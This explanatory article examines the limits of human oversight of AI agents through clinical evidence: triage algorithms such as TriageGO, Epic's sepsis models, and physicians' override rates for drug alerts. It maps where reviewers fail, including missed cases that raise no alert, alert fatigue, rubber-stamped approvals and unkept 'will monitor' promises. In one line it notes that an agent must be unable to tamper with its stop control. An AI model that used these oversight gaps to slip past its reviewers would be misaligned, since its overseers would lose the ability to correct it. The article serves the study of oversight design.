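# Human review of AI agents: what clinical oversight of triage algorithms shows about its limits

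## Triage algorithms and the job given to the human reviewer

Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In US emergency departments, a nurse usually does this within minutes of a patient's arrival, before a physician gets involved. Some hospitals now also show the nurse an algorithm's recommendation, which the nurse can overrule. Companies that build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks rather than only answer questions) rely on much the same safeguard, in which a person can review what the system proposes and stop it. Hospitals have used this safeguard for longer and have kept records.

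Suppose a 59-year-old woman walks in with a headache. She is alert, the pain is bad but bearable, and her pulse and breathing are normal. Most headaches are harmless, but hers might be caused by a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), which needs a scan and treatment quickly. The nurse has to assign her a triage grade without knowing which it is.

The grade is an acuity level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least), on a scale that most US emergency departments use. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) gives the nurse four questions to answer in order. If the patient needs a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing, the grade is level 1. If the situation is high-risk, or the patient is newly confused or in severe pain or distress, the grade is level 2. Active chest pain that suggests a heart problem but needs no immediate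 rescue is level 2. If neither applies, the nurse estimates how many types of resource the visit will use: none means level 5, one means level 4, and more than one means level 3. Blood tests count once however many there are, and a CT scan counts separately. The nurse checks vital signs last, and should reconsider the grade if an adult has a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%.

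The woman with the headache will probably need blood tests and a scan, so she is assigned level 3 unless the nurse suspects a bleed at the second question and assigns her level 2. The scale sets no maximum wait for any level, but a patient's level still affects how long she waits. According to ACEP Now (2023), a magazine for emergency physicians, high-acuity patients get attention within minutes and low-acuity patients often go to a separate stream for quick treatment, while those at level 3 face an uncertain course and a long wait.

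A wrong grade does harm in either direction. Under-triage, a grade milder than the illness, delays care because staff may take other patients first (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2025, *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*). Over-triage, a grade more severe than the illness, is less safe than it looks. If the headache is a migraine and the nurse grades it 2, the woman takes a bed and a place in the scanner queue from someone who may be sicker. *Risk of mortality and cardiopulmonary arrest in critical patients* (2020) describes this harm as indirect but equal to that of under-triage. It is also harder to trace because it falls on another patient, whose record shows only a longer wait.

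### What the algorithm adds

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool used at three US emergency departments. The tool takes what the nurse records on arrival: age, sex, how the patient got there, vital signs, the main complaint and current medical problems. It computes three risk scores, which are the estimated probabilities of death in hospital or admission to intensive care, of emergency surgery, and of any admission to hospital.

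The software uses thresholds to convert the three probabilities into one recommended triage level. If the probability of critical care or surgery is high enough, it recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the probability of admission to choose between 3, 4 and 5. The nurse sees the recommendation within seconds, with a short explanation of which details led to it, and may assign a different level.

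The nurse assigns levels 3 to 5 by how many resources the patient is expected to use, while the algorithm assigns them by how likely the patient is to be admitted. The two usually go together, but they are different quantities, so when the nurse and the software disagree about whether a patient is a 3 or a 4, it is possible that neither has made a mistake.

Choosing a threshold means choosing which errors to accept, and two measures describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the algorithm flags. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true. In an invented department with 1,000 patients, 20 are critically ill. At one threshold, the algorithm flags 100 patients, including 16 of the 20, so its sensitivity is 16/20, or 80%, and its positive predictive value is 16/100, or 16%. At a lower threshold, it flags 250 patients and catches 19 of the 20, which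 raises sensitivity to 95% but reduces positive predictive value to 7.6%. Staff now handle 231 false flags instead of 84 to find three more critically ill patients. In their review of AI-assisted triage, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) also frame the tradeoff as missed critical cases avoided against extra false escalations.

Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. Suppose the threshold stays at its first setting, but only 5 of the 1,000 patients are critically ill. The algorithm performs as well as before, but it now finds 4 of them among roughly 89 flags, so fewer than one flag in twenty is correct. The same arithmetic applies to any monitor for rare events, including one that watches an AI agent.

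Tools like this are a form of clinical decision support. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Clinical Decision Support* applies the term broadly, including to reminders and reference databases. The part relevant to human review is software that gives a clinician a warning, score or recommendation about a particular patient. An alert is a message that such software uses to get the clinician's attention. Many alerts are interruptive, which *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) defines as pop-ups that require the user to act or acknowledge them. An override is a clinician's decision to go against a recommendation or dismiss an alert. Examples include a nurse who examines the woman with the headache and changes a recommended 3 to a 2, and a physician who closes a drug warning without reading it.

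Decision-support software only gives advice, while an agent plans and carries out a series of actions, using tools such as a web browser or a company's payment system. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its designers intend it to operate without the user's involvement. They argue that this is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. Even a very capable agent can be designed to consult its user before every step.

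### Four places for the human to stand

Designers who decide how much autonomy an agent has also decide what role the human plays. Feng and colleagues sort the possible arrangements by the user's role, which ranges from operator, who does most of the planning, through collaborator, consultant and approver, to observer. Sorting by when the system requires human judgement is more convenient for comparing agents with hospital software, because the timing determines what the person can see and still change.

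A person can receive advice before deciding, as a triage nurse does when the screen shows a recommended level. The least autonomous agent that Feng and colleagues describe also works this way. It helps with research into the economic effects of generative AI, suggesting search queries when the user opens a browser and lines of code when the user starts to analyse data, and the user decides what to do with them. The great strength of this arrangement is that the human handles every case. But the advice may arrive before the human has formed a view, which can lead to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking.

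In other systems, the human does other work until an alert interrupts. For example, a hospital physician gets a pop-up about a dangerous drug combination. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around agents, proposes a similar arrangement, in which the program coordinating the agents requests manual review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. This saves a great deal of human time, but a case the software fails to flag gets no review, and frequent false alarms can cause alert fatigue, in which people respond properly less often.

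In the third arrangement, the system prepares an action and waits for approval. Hospital software seldom acts on patients by itself, so the nearest clinical example is a ready-made set of orders for a given condition, which takes effect only when a clinician signs it. The arrangement is common with agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent that asks the user to confirm before it takes actions with real-world consequences. If nobody answers an approval prompt like this, nothing happens, so in principle it is a stronger check than an alert, which a busy person can ignore. But approval prompts also delay the work, and people who face many of them may start approving them without reading them.

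Finally, a person can check a sample afterwards. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) checked an algorithm they used to assess, from medical records, whether past triage grades had been right. Two clinicians read each of 200 randomly chosen records without knowing the algorithm's result. A company could do the same with an agent that issues small refunds, by having a supervisor read fifty of its decisions each week. These reviewers have time and often know how things turned out, but they come too late to help the patient in the record. Late review is more useful for an agent whose actions can be undone, such as issuing refunds.

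These arrangements are easy to combine. A hospital can give nurses a recommendation when a patient arrives, send alerts to the ward and audit a sample of charts every month. An AI agent can run under a monitor and still need human approval before it spends money.

### The steps of a review

Wherever the human stands, a review corrects an error only if several things happen:

1. The error appears in what the reviewer can see.
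2. The reviewer looks at it.
3. The reviewer judges the case independently, on its own evidence rather than on the system's conclusion.
4. The reviewer has the authority and the time to change the outcome.
5. The reviewer learns afterwards whether the change was right.

If the woman with the headache does have a hemorrhage and the algorithm recommends level 3, the nurse can catch the error by comparing the recommendation with the patient. A nurse who clicks through to the next patient has failed at the second step. One who examines her, feels uneasy and then defers to the recommendation has failed at the third. The two failures look identical from the outside because the record shows in both cases that the nurse agreed with the software.

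The first four steps must all succeed for the reviewer to correct an error, so the review can be unreliable even if each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeds nine times in ten when the earlier ones have succeeded, the reviewer corrects about 66% of the errors (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). These figures are invented, but they show how a hospital or a company can find nothing badly wrong with any single part of its review and still let a third of the errors through. Effort spent on one step may also be wasted if another is much weaker. For example, better explanations on the screen don't help a nurse who has no time to read them.

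Reviewers may have the authority to override an algorithm without feeling safe using it. *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses’ intention* (Jiang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) examines a triage system in Shanghai that lets nurses accept, question or override the recommended level and leaves the final decision to them. It also examines whether nurses felt able to override or report a concern without fear of blame. A nurse who expects trouble for every override that turns out badly, and none for following the software, has good reason not to override. Colleagues can add to the pressure. The Emergency Nurses Association warns of staff who push the triage nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is crowded.

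*Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a triage nurse has three to five minutes to put together the complaint, the vital signs and the history. Any disagreement with an algorithm has to fit into the same few minutes. To have authority over an agent, a reviewer also needs a working way to pause, stop or reverse what it is doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with that control.

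The fifth step helps later patients rather than the current one. A nurse who upgrades the woman to level 2 may finish the shift without hearing what the scan showed, and so never learn whether that kind of unease is worth acting on. A reviewer who doesn't get this feedback can grow more confident over the years without getting better, and so can a hospital that counts overrides but never checks which were right.

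### Why medicine is a useful test

Clinical decision support systems were first used in the 1980s, according to *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020). The idea of learning from accumulated records is about as old. *Personalizing Drug Selection Using Advanced Clinical Decision Support* (2009) quotes a 1988 forecast by a researcher named McDonald, who expected electronic records to allow both automatic error checks and systematic analysis of past cases.

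Hospitals can also record how clinicians respond. When a pop-up requires an acknowledgment, the hospital can log the time and often a stated reason. When a patient's condition changes before a physician has seen them and the nurse amends the acuity level, the handbook requires the nurse to document the change, the reason for it and what the nurse did next.

Above all, the medical record usually contains what happened to the patient afterwards, which is good evidence of whether a reviewer was right. Sax and colleagues (2023) used such records to grade triage decisions after the fact. They ranked treatments by how critical they were. A level 3 patient who went on to need one of the most critical kinds counted as under-triaged, and a level 2 or 3 patient who used fewer than two types of resource counted as over-triaged. This method uses hindsight, which the nurse never has, but it can still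 mislabel a correct decision. In their 2025 study, Sax and colleagues noticed that some heart attack patients whom paramedics had already diagnosed passed straight through the emergency department to the team that would treat them. They received no critical treatment on the way, so the rule labelled them over-triaged, although level 1 was correct.

Human oversight of agents has not yet been studied in nearly this depth. The companion report to the Singapore Consensus lists how people oversee agents in real use, and when that oversight shifts, as a priority for future research. Until more of that research exists, it is reasonable to use the clinical evidence to ask which steps of a review fail, how often, and whether to expect the same failures with agents. Failures caused by the limits of human attention should occur wherever people review machines, while those caused by how a particular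 hospital sets its thresholds or staffs its night shift may not occur elsewhere.

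## How a triage score reaches a clinician, and which errors never do

In the emergency departments that Levin and colleagues studied, the nurse sees a recommended triage level for every patient, even when that level is wrong. Software that only sends alerts shows clinicians nothing about the patients it misses.

### From arrival to a recommended level

The tool in that study, TriageGO, came from Johns Hopkins. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Tool Developed to Assist with Triage in the Emergency Department* reports that Beckman Coulter, a diagnostics company, later bought it. In the same article, Levin says the tool is meant to help nurses identify more low-risk patients, who can then leave the department sooner.

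The algorithm uses five vital signs: heart rate, breathing rate, temperature, blood oxygen and systolic blood pressure. For the woman with the headache, all five are unremarkable. A bleed around the brain typically causes a headache that becomes severe very suddenly, but Levin and colleagues list no separate input for how quickly pain began. Unless the nurse includes this in the recorded complaint, the calculation leaves out one of the best clues, even if the nurse has asked about it.

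The tool uses a random forest, according to JikGuard's news article *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025). A random forest averages the results of many decision trees, each of which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether their pulse is above 110. Each hospital gets its own version of the tool.

The tool uses emergency surgery, critical care (death or intensive care) and hospital admission as proxies for urgency, but they miss some urgent cases. It defines emergency surgery as any operation in a dedicated operating room within 12 hours of the decision to admit, transfer or discharge the patient. Someone with a severe allergic reaction needs adrenaline within minutes, but may recover in the department and go home that evening. That patient has none of the three outcomes, so the visit looks low-risk in the data.

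The thresholds also discard some information. If the cutoff for critical care were 5%, for example, a patient at 5.1% would get a recommendation of level 2 and a patient at 4.9% might get level 3, though their risks are practically the same. A nurse who knew how close the second patient was to the cutoff might reassess the patient.

The explanation beside the recommended level relies on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here, the players are the patient's details. The method calculates how much the predicted risk changes when each detail is added to those already included, averaged over every order in which the details could be added. These contributions add up to the difference between this patient's risk and the average. For example, if the average risk of critical care is 3% and this patient's is 9%, age might add 2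 points and a fast pulse 5, while normal blood oxygen subtracts 1. The software then puts the contributions into plain language.

The explanation helps with some errors. If it cites a pulse of 150 and the nurse has just counted 75, someone has mistyped the figure. But it can only describe what the calculation used, so it won't reveal a detail that nobody entered.

In the departments using it, TriageGO also prompted nurses to say whether they agreed with its recommendation. UMass Memorial Health, a hospital group in Massachusetts, uses a similar tool named KATE. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that managers there assured the nurses' union that nurses would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the software. A manager recalls that in KATE's first weeks, a nurse disagreed with its assessment of how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes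 later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse decided that the tool had been right.

That story persuaded staff, but it depends on the disagreement. If KATE had also rated the case as mild, the nurses would have remembered an unexpected seizure and might never have considered it a software error.

### What changed in three departments

Taylor and colleagues tested TriageGO in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (NEJM AI, 2025). They compared 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one health system, from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each department started using the tool.

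Before the change, nurses assigned level 1 or 2 to 78.8% of the patients who turned out to need critical care. Afterwards, they assigned those levels to 83.1%. For patients who needed emergency surgery, the share fell from 41.2% to 39.2%, which is not a statistically significant change. The share of all visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%.

After the change, nurses graded a larger share of the patients who needed critical care as urgent, but the urgent group stayed about the same size. The counts that Levin and colleagues give imply 22,769 visits at level 1 or 2 before the change and 22,721 after it, even though total visits rose by about 9%. This is the best evidence in the study that triage improved, rather than nurses just becoming more cautious and grading more people as urgent.

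Nurses still gave about one in six critical-care patients a level of 3 or milder. The surgery result is harder to interpret, because a stable patient with appendicitis may have an operation within 12 hours and still reasonably be a level 3. Nurses graded 39.2% of surgery patients as urgent, but they did not necessarily get the other 60.8% wrong. Still, the tool's separate score for emergency surgery made no measurable difference to how many of these patients they graded as urgent.

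The median emergency department stay also fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attributed 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other changes. JikGuard reports that high-acuity patients waited over two hours less to go to critical care. Taylor and colleagues did not follow patients after they left the department, so it is unknown whether they ended up healthier.

A before-and-after comparison has no control group of similar departments without the tool, so anything else that changed at the same time can look like an effect of the tool. Each period lasted 180 days, so the two fell in roughly opposite halves of the year. If a department's "before" period was in winter and its "after" period was in summer, the mix of patients would also have changed, with less flu and pneumonia in the second period. The three departments started using the tool at different times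 between May 2021 and April 2023, which makes it less likely that one outside event explains all the results. But three departments are too few for differences between the periods to cancel out reliably, and those years also covered much of the Covid-19 pandemic.

The manufacturer funded the study. The later economic paper by Levin and colleagues also lists Danaher Diagnostics and Radiometer, two companies in the same corporate group as Beckman Coulter, among its authors' employers. Levin and colleagues estimate that the faster flow added $12.6 million to the hospitals' operating margin if most of their costs are fixed, but only $0.9 million if every visit costs the same. These financial ties are a good reason to want the study repeated by people with no stake in the product, preferably with some departments assigned at random to wait for it, but they don't make the accuracy figures wrong.

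### Why agreement does not explain accuracy

Taylor and colleagues also sorted nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. Those who agreed often were generally more accurate than the tool alone, while those who seldom agreed were less accurate. A manager might conclude that nurses should agree more often.

But the same pattern can appear when the tool has no influence on anyone. Suppose there are only two grades, urgent and not urgent, and the tool is right 80% of the time. One nurse is right 90% of the time, another is right 60% of the time, and neither sees the tool's grades. If their errors are unrelated to the tool's, the better nurse agrees with it in 74% of cases (0.9 × 0.8 when both are right, plus 0.1 × 0.2 when both are wrong), and the weaker nurse agrees in 56%. So the nurse who agrees with the tool more often is more accurate than it, and the nurse who agrees less often is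 less accurate.

Taylor and colleagues themselves suggest, in a passage that JikGuard quotes, that the nurses who often agreed with the tool may simply have had better clinical judgement, including about when to follow it. Working conditions could have a similar effect. A nurse who mostly works quiet shifts with straightforward patients would tend both to agree with the tool and to be right.

A nurse who accepted every recommendation would be exactly as accurate as the tool. A nurse can do better only by disagreeing with the tool and being right, so the high-agreement nurses must have beaten it through their disagreements, however few. Pressing the weaker nurses to agree more might bring their accuracy closer to the tool's, but putting the same pressure on the better nurses could harm patients.

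A hospital could learn more by hiding the algorithm's recommendation for a random half of patients and comparing the triage grades the same nurses give with and without it. Studies from several branches of medicine bear on the larger question of how accurate a clinician and an algorithm are together.

### Alerts that never fire

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the organs begin to fail. Prompt treatment saves lives, but sepsis is difficult to recognise early, so hospitals have tried to automate the warning. Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a sepsis model that hundreds of US hospitals adopted. The model scores each patient every 15 minutes and sends an alert if the score reaches a threshold.

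In 2021, Wong, Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of the original model on nearly 40,000 hospitalizations. About 7% of the patients had sepsis. The model flagged 33% of the patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly left 83% of those without it unflagged (its specificity).

At those rates, 70 patients in 1,000 admissions have sepsis. The model flags 23 of them and misses 47. It also flags about 158 of the 930 patients who don't have sepsis. Staff therefore receive alerts for about 181 patients, and roughly one in eight of them has sepsis.

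The 158 false alarms are annoying, but staff can see and dismiss them, whereas the 47 misses generate no message to accept or reject. If a hospital examined every response to an alert and found that its physicians had handled all 181 patients perfectly, it would still learn nothing about the 47 missed patients.

This doesn't mean that all 47 go untreated, since nurses and physicians still see them and may recognise sepsis unaided. Let *s* be the model's sensitivity, *r* the chance that staff respond correctly to a true alert, and *u* the chance that they recognise a patient whom the model missed. The share of sepsis patients who get the right response is then:

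*s* × *r* + (1 − *s*) × *u*

With *s* at 0.33, and invented values of 0.9 for *r* and 0.5 for *u*, the result is about 63%. Raising *r* to 1, a perfect response to alerts, adds 3.3 percentage points. Raising *u* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds 6.7 points, about twice as much, because about twice as many sepsis patients are unflagged as flagged. An alert system could also lower *u* if staff start to treat the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is fine.

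The model and the clinicians may also miss the same patients. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic built the model from cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. In effect, the model predicted which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. A model built that way is likely to be weakest on patients whom clinicians overlook, where a second check would be most useful. Of the 2,552 sepsis patients in the Michigan data, the model flagged only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

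The difference in definitions also explains why Epic had reported much better results. Both sides measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, while the Michigan researchers found 0.63.

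Patients use some triage tools before they have met a clinician. Online symptom checkers advise people whether to seek care, and if one wrongly tells someone to stay at home, no nurse is there to notice. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, looked for real-world studies of such tools and found only four, all on systems that follow fixed rules rather than use machine learning. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, partly because the studies defined it differently. None of the four assessed adverse events. A Dutch study of an app that advises people whether to call a doctor compared the app's advice with a nurse's for only 126 of 4,456 respondents, and the app's advice was too mild for 14 of the 126.

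### The revised sepsis model

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which hospitals can fit to their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, with the original version running in the background. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. At thresholds giving 60% sensitivity, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

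At Oregon Health & Science University, one of the four systems, sepsis was about as common as in the 2021 study, and the new model's specificity was 88%. The table applies the model's results there to the same 1,000 admissions. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined sepsis differently.

| In 1,000 admissions, 70 with sepsis | Original model, Michigan, 2021 | Revised model, Oregon, 2026 |
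|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, flagged | 23 | 42 |
| Sepsis, not flagged | 47 | 28 |
| No sepsis, flagged | 158 | 112 |
| No sepsis, not flagged | 772 | 818 |

The new version reduces both kinds of error, but many hospitals don't have it yet. According to Epic, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original.

The 28 remaining misses follow from the choice of 60% sensitivity, and a hospital can reduce them by lowering the threshold. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran a locally trained copy of the new model at Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9 on the model's scale of 0 to 100, it found 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters,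 and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, a threshold of 18 found 69% of cases and flagged more than a third of all patients in that group.

Hospitals can't simply copy one another's thresholds. To reach 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues needed a threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, its staff would have seen fewer alerts, which might have looked like an improvement, but the model would have missed more patients.

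The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour of a visit and before a blood count result was available, because the model's scores in that hour are unreliable without one. They made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30.1% at Michigan. If none of them would have received a useful alert, the model gave a timely warning for about 54% of all sepsis patients at Emory (0.60 × 0.902) and 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699).

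The evaluation also misses some patients with sepsis. The study counts a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians ordered a culture, a laboratory test for infection, and gave antibiotics. As Wong and colleagues acknowledge, this definition leaves out anyone with sepsis who never received that treatment. If the model sends no alert and the physicians don't suspect an infection either, the patient counts as a correct negative. The measured sensitivity is therefore probably too high, and nobody can tell from these records by how much.

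In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the new sepsis model, without local fitting, on 31,951 hospitalizations at three hospitals around Boston. The model did well when judged by one score per hospitalization, with an AUC of 0.86 and a sensitivity of 62%. That score was the highest in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest of the whole stay for everyone else. A physician on the ward doesn't know which eight hours will matter, so the researchers also checked the scores hour by hour against whether sepsis developed in the next eight hours. On that measure, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Efforts to reduce the number of alerts can cause further misses.

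They then simulated a common remedy, muting further alerts about a patient for eight hours after the first. The AUC dropped to 0.53, barely better than chance. Tuttle and colleagues think this is because patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early alert that looks false at the time, and muting then hides the warnings closer to onset. The figure may exaggerate the harm, since staff did receive the early alert and some would watch the patient more closely. Wong and colleagues recommend muting to keep the number of alerts manageable, but a hospital that does so should check which later warnings it is suppressing.

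### Good ranking and a usable threshold

Research on AI triage more often reports how well algorithms rank patients than how many they miss at a particular cutoff. Ashour and El-Banna's meta-analysis combined four studies that used AI to predict critical illness or deterioration among adults in emergency departments. The pooled AUC was 0.874. The studies varied widely, and the prediction interval, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall, was 0.803 to 0.922.

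An AUC of 0.874 means that the algorithm ranks a critically ill patient above a less ill one about seven times in eight. Nurses don't choose between pairs of patients in which one is known to be critically ill. The hospital sets a threshold, but the AUC summarises performance across every possible threshold, including many that no hospital would use.

Suppose the scores of critically ill patients and of everyone else follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an AUC of 0.874. In a department with 1,000 patients, 20 of them critically ill, a threshold with 80% specificity catches about 16 of the 20 and also flags 196 patients who are not critically ill. A threshold with 95% specificity catches about 10 and flags 49 others. The AUC is the same at both thresholds, but the second misses about 10 critically ill patients, compared with about 4 for the first.

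A higher AUC doesn't guarantee more trustworthy alerts, either. In the four-system sepsis study, the model ranked patients better at MetroHealth in Cleveland (AUC 0.92) than in Oregon (0.85). Yet with sensitivity at 60% in both places, 20% of flagged patients had sepsis at MetroHealth, compared with 26% in Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth.

Ashour and El-Banna conclude that AUC does not establish that an algorithm is better at the thresholds clinicians use, or that patients do better. They also modelled AI-assisted triage across 10,000 emergency visits and projected 12 to 38 fewer missed cases of critical illness, but also 45 to 120 more false escalations. Those ranges depend on assumptions about how common critical illness is and where the hospital sets its threshold. To measure the actual numbers, a hospital has to find out what happened to the patients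 its algorithm did not flag.

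## What override rates show and what they hide

Hospitals often use records of the alerts that do reach clinicians to calculate an override rate, which is the share of those alerts that clinicians override. If physicians receive 1,000 drug warnings in a month and override 900, the rate is 90%.

Suppose the scan is clear and the woman with the headache has a migraine. She already takes fluoxetine, an antidepressant, and the physician orders sumatriptan, a common migraine drug. An alert appears, warning that the combination can cause serotonin syndrome, a potentially dangerous reaction. The physician clicks "override" and signs the order. The hospital counts one override whether the physician weighed the risk or never read the alert.

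### What a click records

When an alert interrupts the physician, the log records which button the physician pressed. A passive alert, such as a line of text beside the order, needs no response, so researchers infer the physician's reaction from whether the order changed. Either method can give a wrong picture of what treatment the patient got.

Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, studied passive alerts in the emergency department of a Seoul hospital. Their earlier study there had relied on the log alone and found an override rate of 61.9%. This time they read the patients' records for 382 alerts, 200 logged as overridden and 182 as not. Many physicians had removed an order after an alert and then entered the same drug again within 48 hours. Counting those cases as overrides brought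 the total to 355, so physicians had overridden at least 155 of the 182 alerts they appeared to have followed.

A log can also make acceptance look more common than it is. *Clinical Usefulness of Drug-Disease Interaction Alerts from a Clinical Decision Support System*, by Poly, Islam and Li, examines MedGuard, which warns physicians at a Taipei hospital when a drug does not seem to fit the patient's recorded illnesses. Physicians overrode 545 of 1,409 alerts, or 38.7%, which is low for this kind of software. But they could also accept an alert without changing the prescription. The figures for each department add up to 643 accepted alerts, and physicians changed no drug after 571 of them. If an override means an unchanged order, as in the Seoul study, the override rate in Taipei was at least 79%.

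Some researchers use a stricter measure. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates by Patient Race* counts a response only if the alert led to an action, such as placing an order or documenting a diagnosis, and does not count acknowledgment alone.

Overrides also vary in how much effort they take. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* describes a Japanese hospital where physicians who wanted to override an alert had to get a password, which changed daily, from a pharmacist. They still overrode 65.3% of alerts, but only after a pharmacist had explained the danger. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, software introduced in 2015 let physicians dismiss every interaction alert on the screen with one click. Acceptance of one common warning, about the antidepressant citalopram and the stomach drug omeprazole,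 fell from 29.6% under the old software to 8.9%. The two drugs were no safer together than before, but the screen and the number of other alerts had changed.

### Why "will monitor" means little

Many systems prompt physicians to give a reason when they override an alert. The reason could show whether the override was considered or careless, and it gives the hospital a record if the patient comes to harm.

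*Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) reports data on 3.1 million interaction alerts from ten US sites. Clinicians overrode 91% of them. The sites offered 177 different override reasons, including 100 at a single site. Seven sites listed reasons that could not apply to a drug interaction, such as "patient is NOT pregnant", and clinicians chose such reasons 84,911 times. Wright and colleagues suspect that many users pick the first item or a random one to get past the screen. Only two sites required a reason. At the others, clinicians gave one for between 8% and 82% of overrides.

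In about 12,000 overrides, clinicians chose a reason that meant they agreed with the alert, such as a plan to stop the other drug. A hospital that counts only override clicks would record these as rejected advice.

The most common kind of reason, about 40% of those given, was a promise to monitor the patient or take precautions. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that physicians at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of interaction alerts. Monitoring was also the most common reason there, with physicians giving "will monitor as recommended" in a third of cases.

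Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, checked whether physicians kept that promise. They reviewed 496 overrides by the 62 prescribers who overrode interaction alerts most often in Boston-area primary care practices. In 121 cases, the override was appropriate and the prescriber had promised to monitor the patient as recommended. Records showed that monitoring took place in only 43 of those cases (35.5%). The deadlines were not always tight, since a blood test for muscle damage counted if the prescriber ordered it within 12 weeks.

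The prescribers who chose "will monitor" may have intended to do so. In most systems, that choice doesn't order a test, so the physician has to remember to order one separately. The Boston software offered to order follow-up tests at the moment of the override, but most of the monitoring still didn't happen. These prescribers had the most overrides in the network, so other physicians may follow through more reliably.

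### How often physicians override, and how often they are right

*Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of drug interaction alerts. The pooled override rate was 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides that were inappropriate varied much more widely, from 3.2% to over 90%. Knowing that a hospital's override rate is near 80% therefore tells us very little about whether its physicians are dismissing irrelevant alerts or ignoring real dangers.

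A single rule in the software can account for much of a hospital's override rate. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at a large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Almost half of the alerts concerned one combination of two types of blood thinner. The software looked for interactions over too long a period, so it may have been warning about patients who were switching from one drug to the other. If prescribers overrode every one of those alerts, they overrode about 76% of the rest, and deleting that rule would cut the hospital's override rate by 12 points without any change in their behavior. When pharmacists at the hospital reviewed overrides, they recommended a change in just 3.2% of cases.

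To judge whether an override was appropriate, researchers usually have pharmacists or physicians read the patient's chart and apply written criteria. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), a review of 23 studies, found that independent reviewers nearly always agreed. This means they applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria can still be wrong or too lenient. Some criteria accept "will monitor" as a reason for an override if monitoring would protect the patient. Slight and colleagues judged 338 of their 496 overrides (68%) appropriate, but found that the prescriber had taken the necessary action in only 214 of those. Counting only those 214 as appropriate lowers the rate to 43%.

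Criteria for judging overrides can also be too strict. Slight and colleagues classed every override of a serotonin syndrome warning as inappropriate, which would include the override for the woman with the migraine who received fluoxetine and sumatriptan. A headache specialist might disagree. If another panel had accepted the 34 overrides that carried only this risk, the share judged appropriate would have risen from 68% to 75%.

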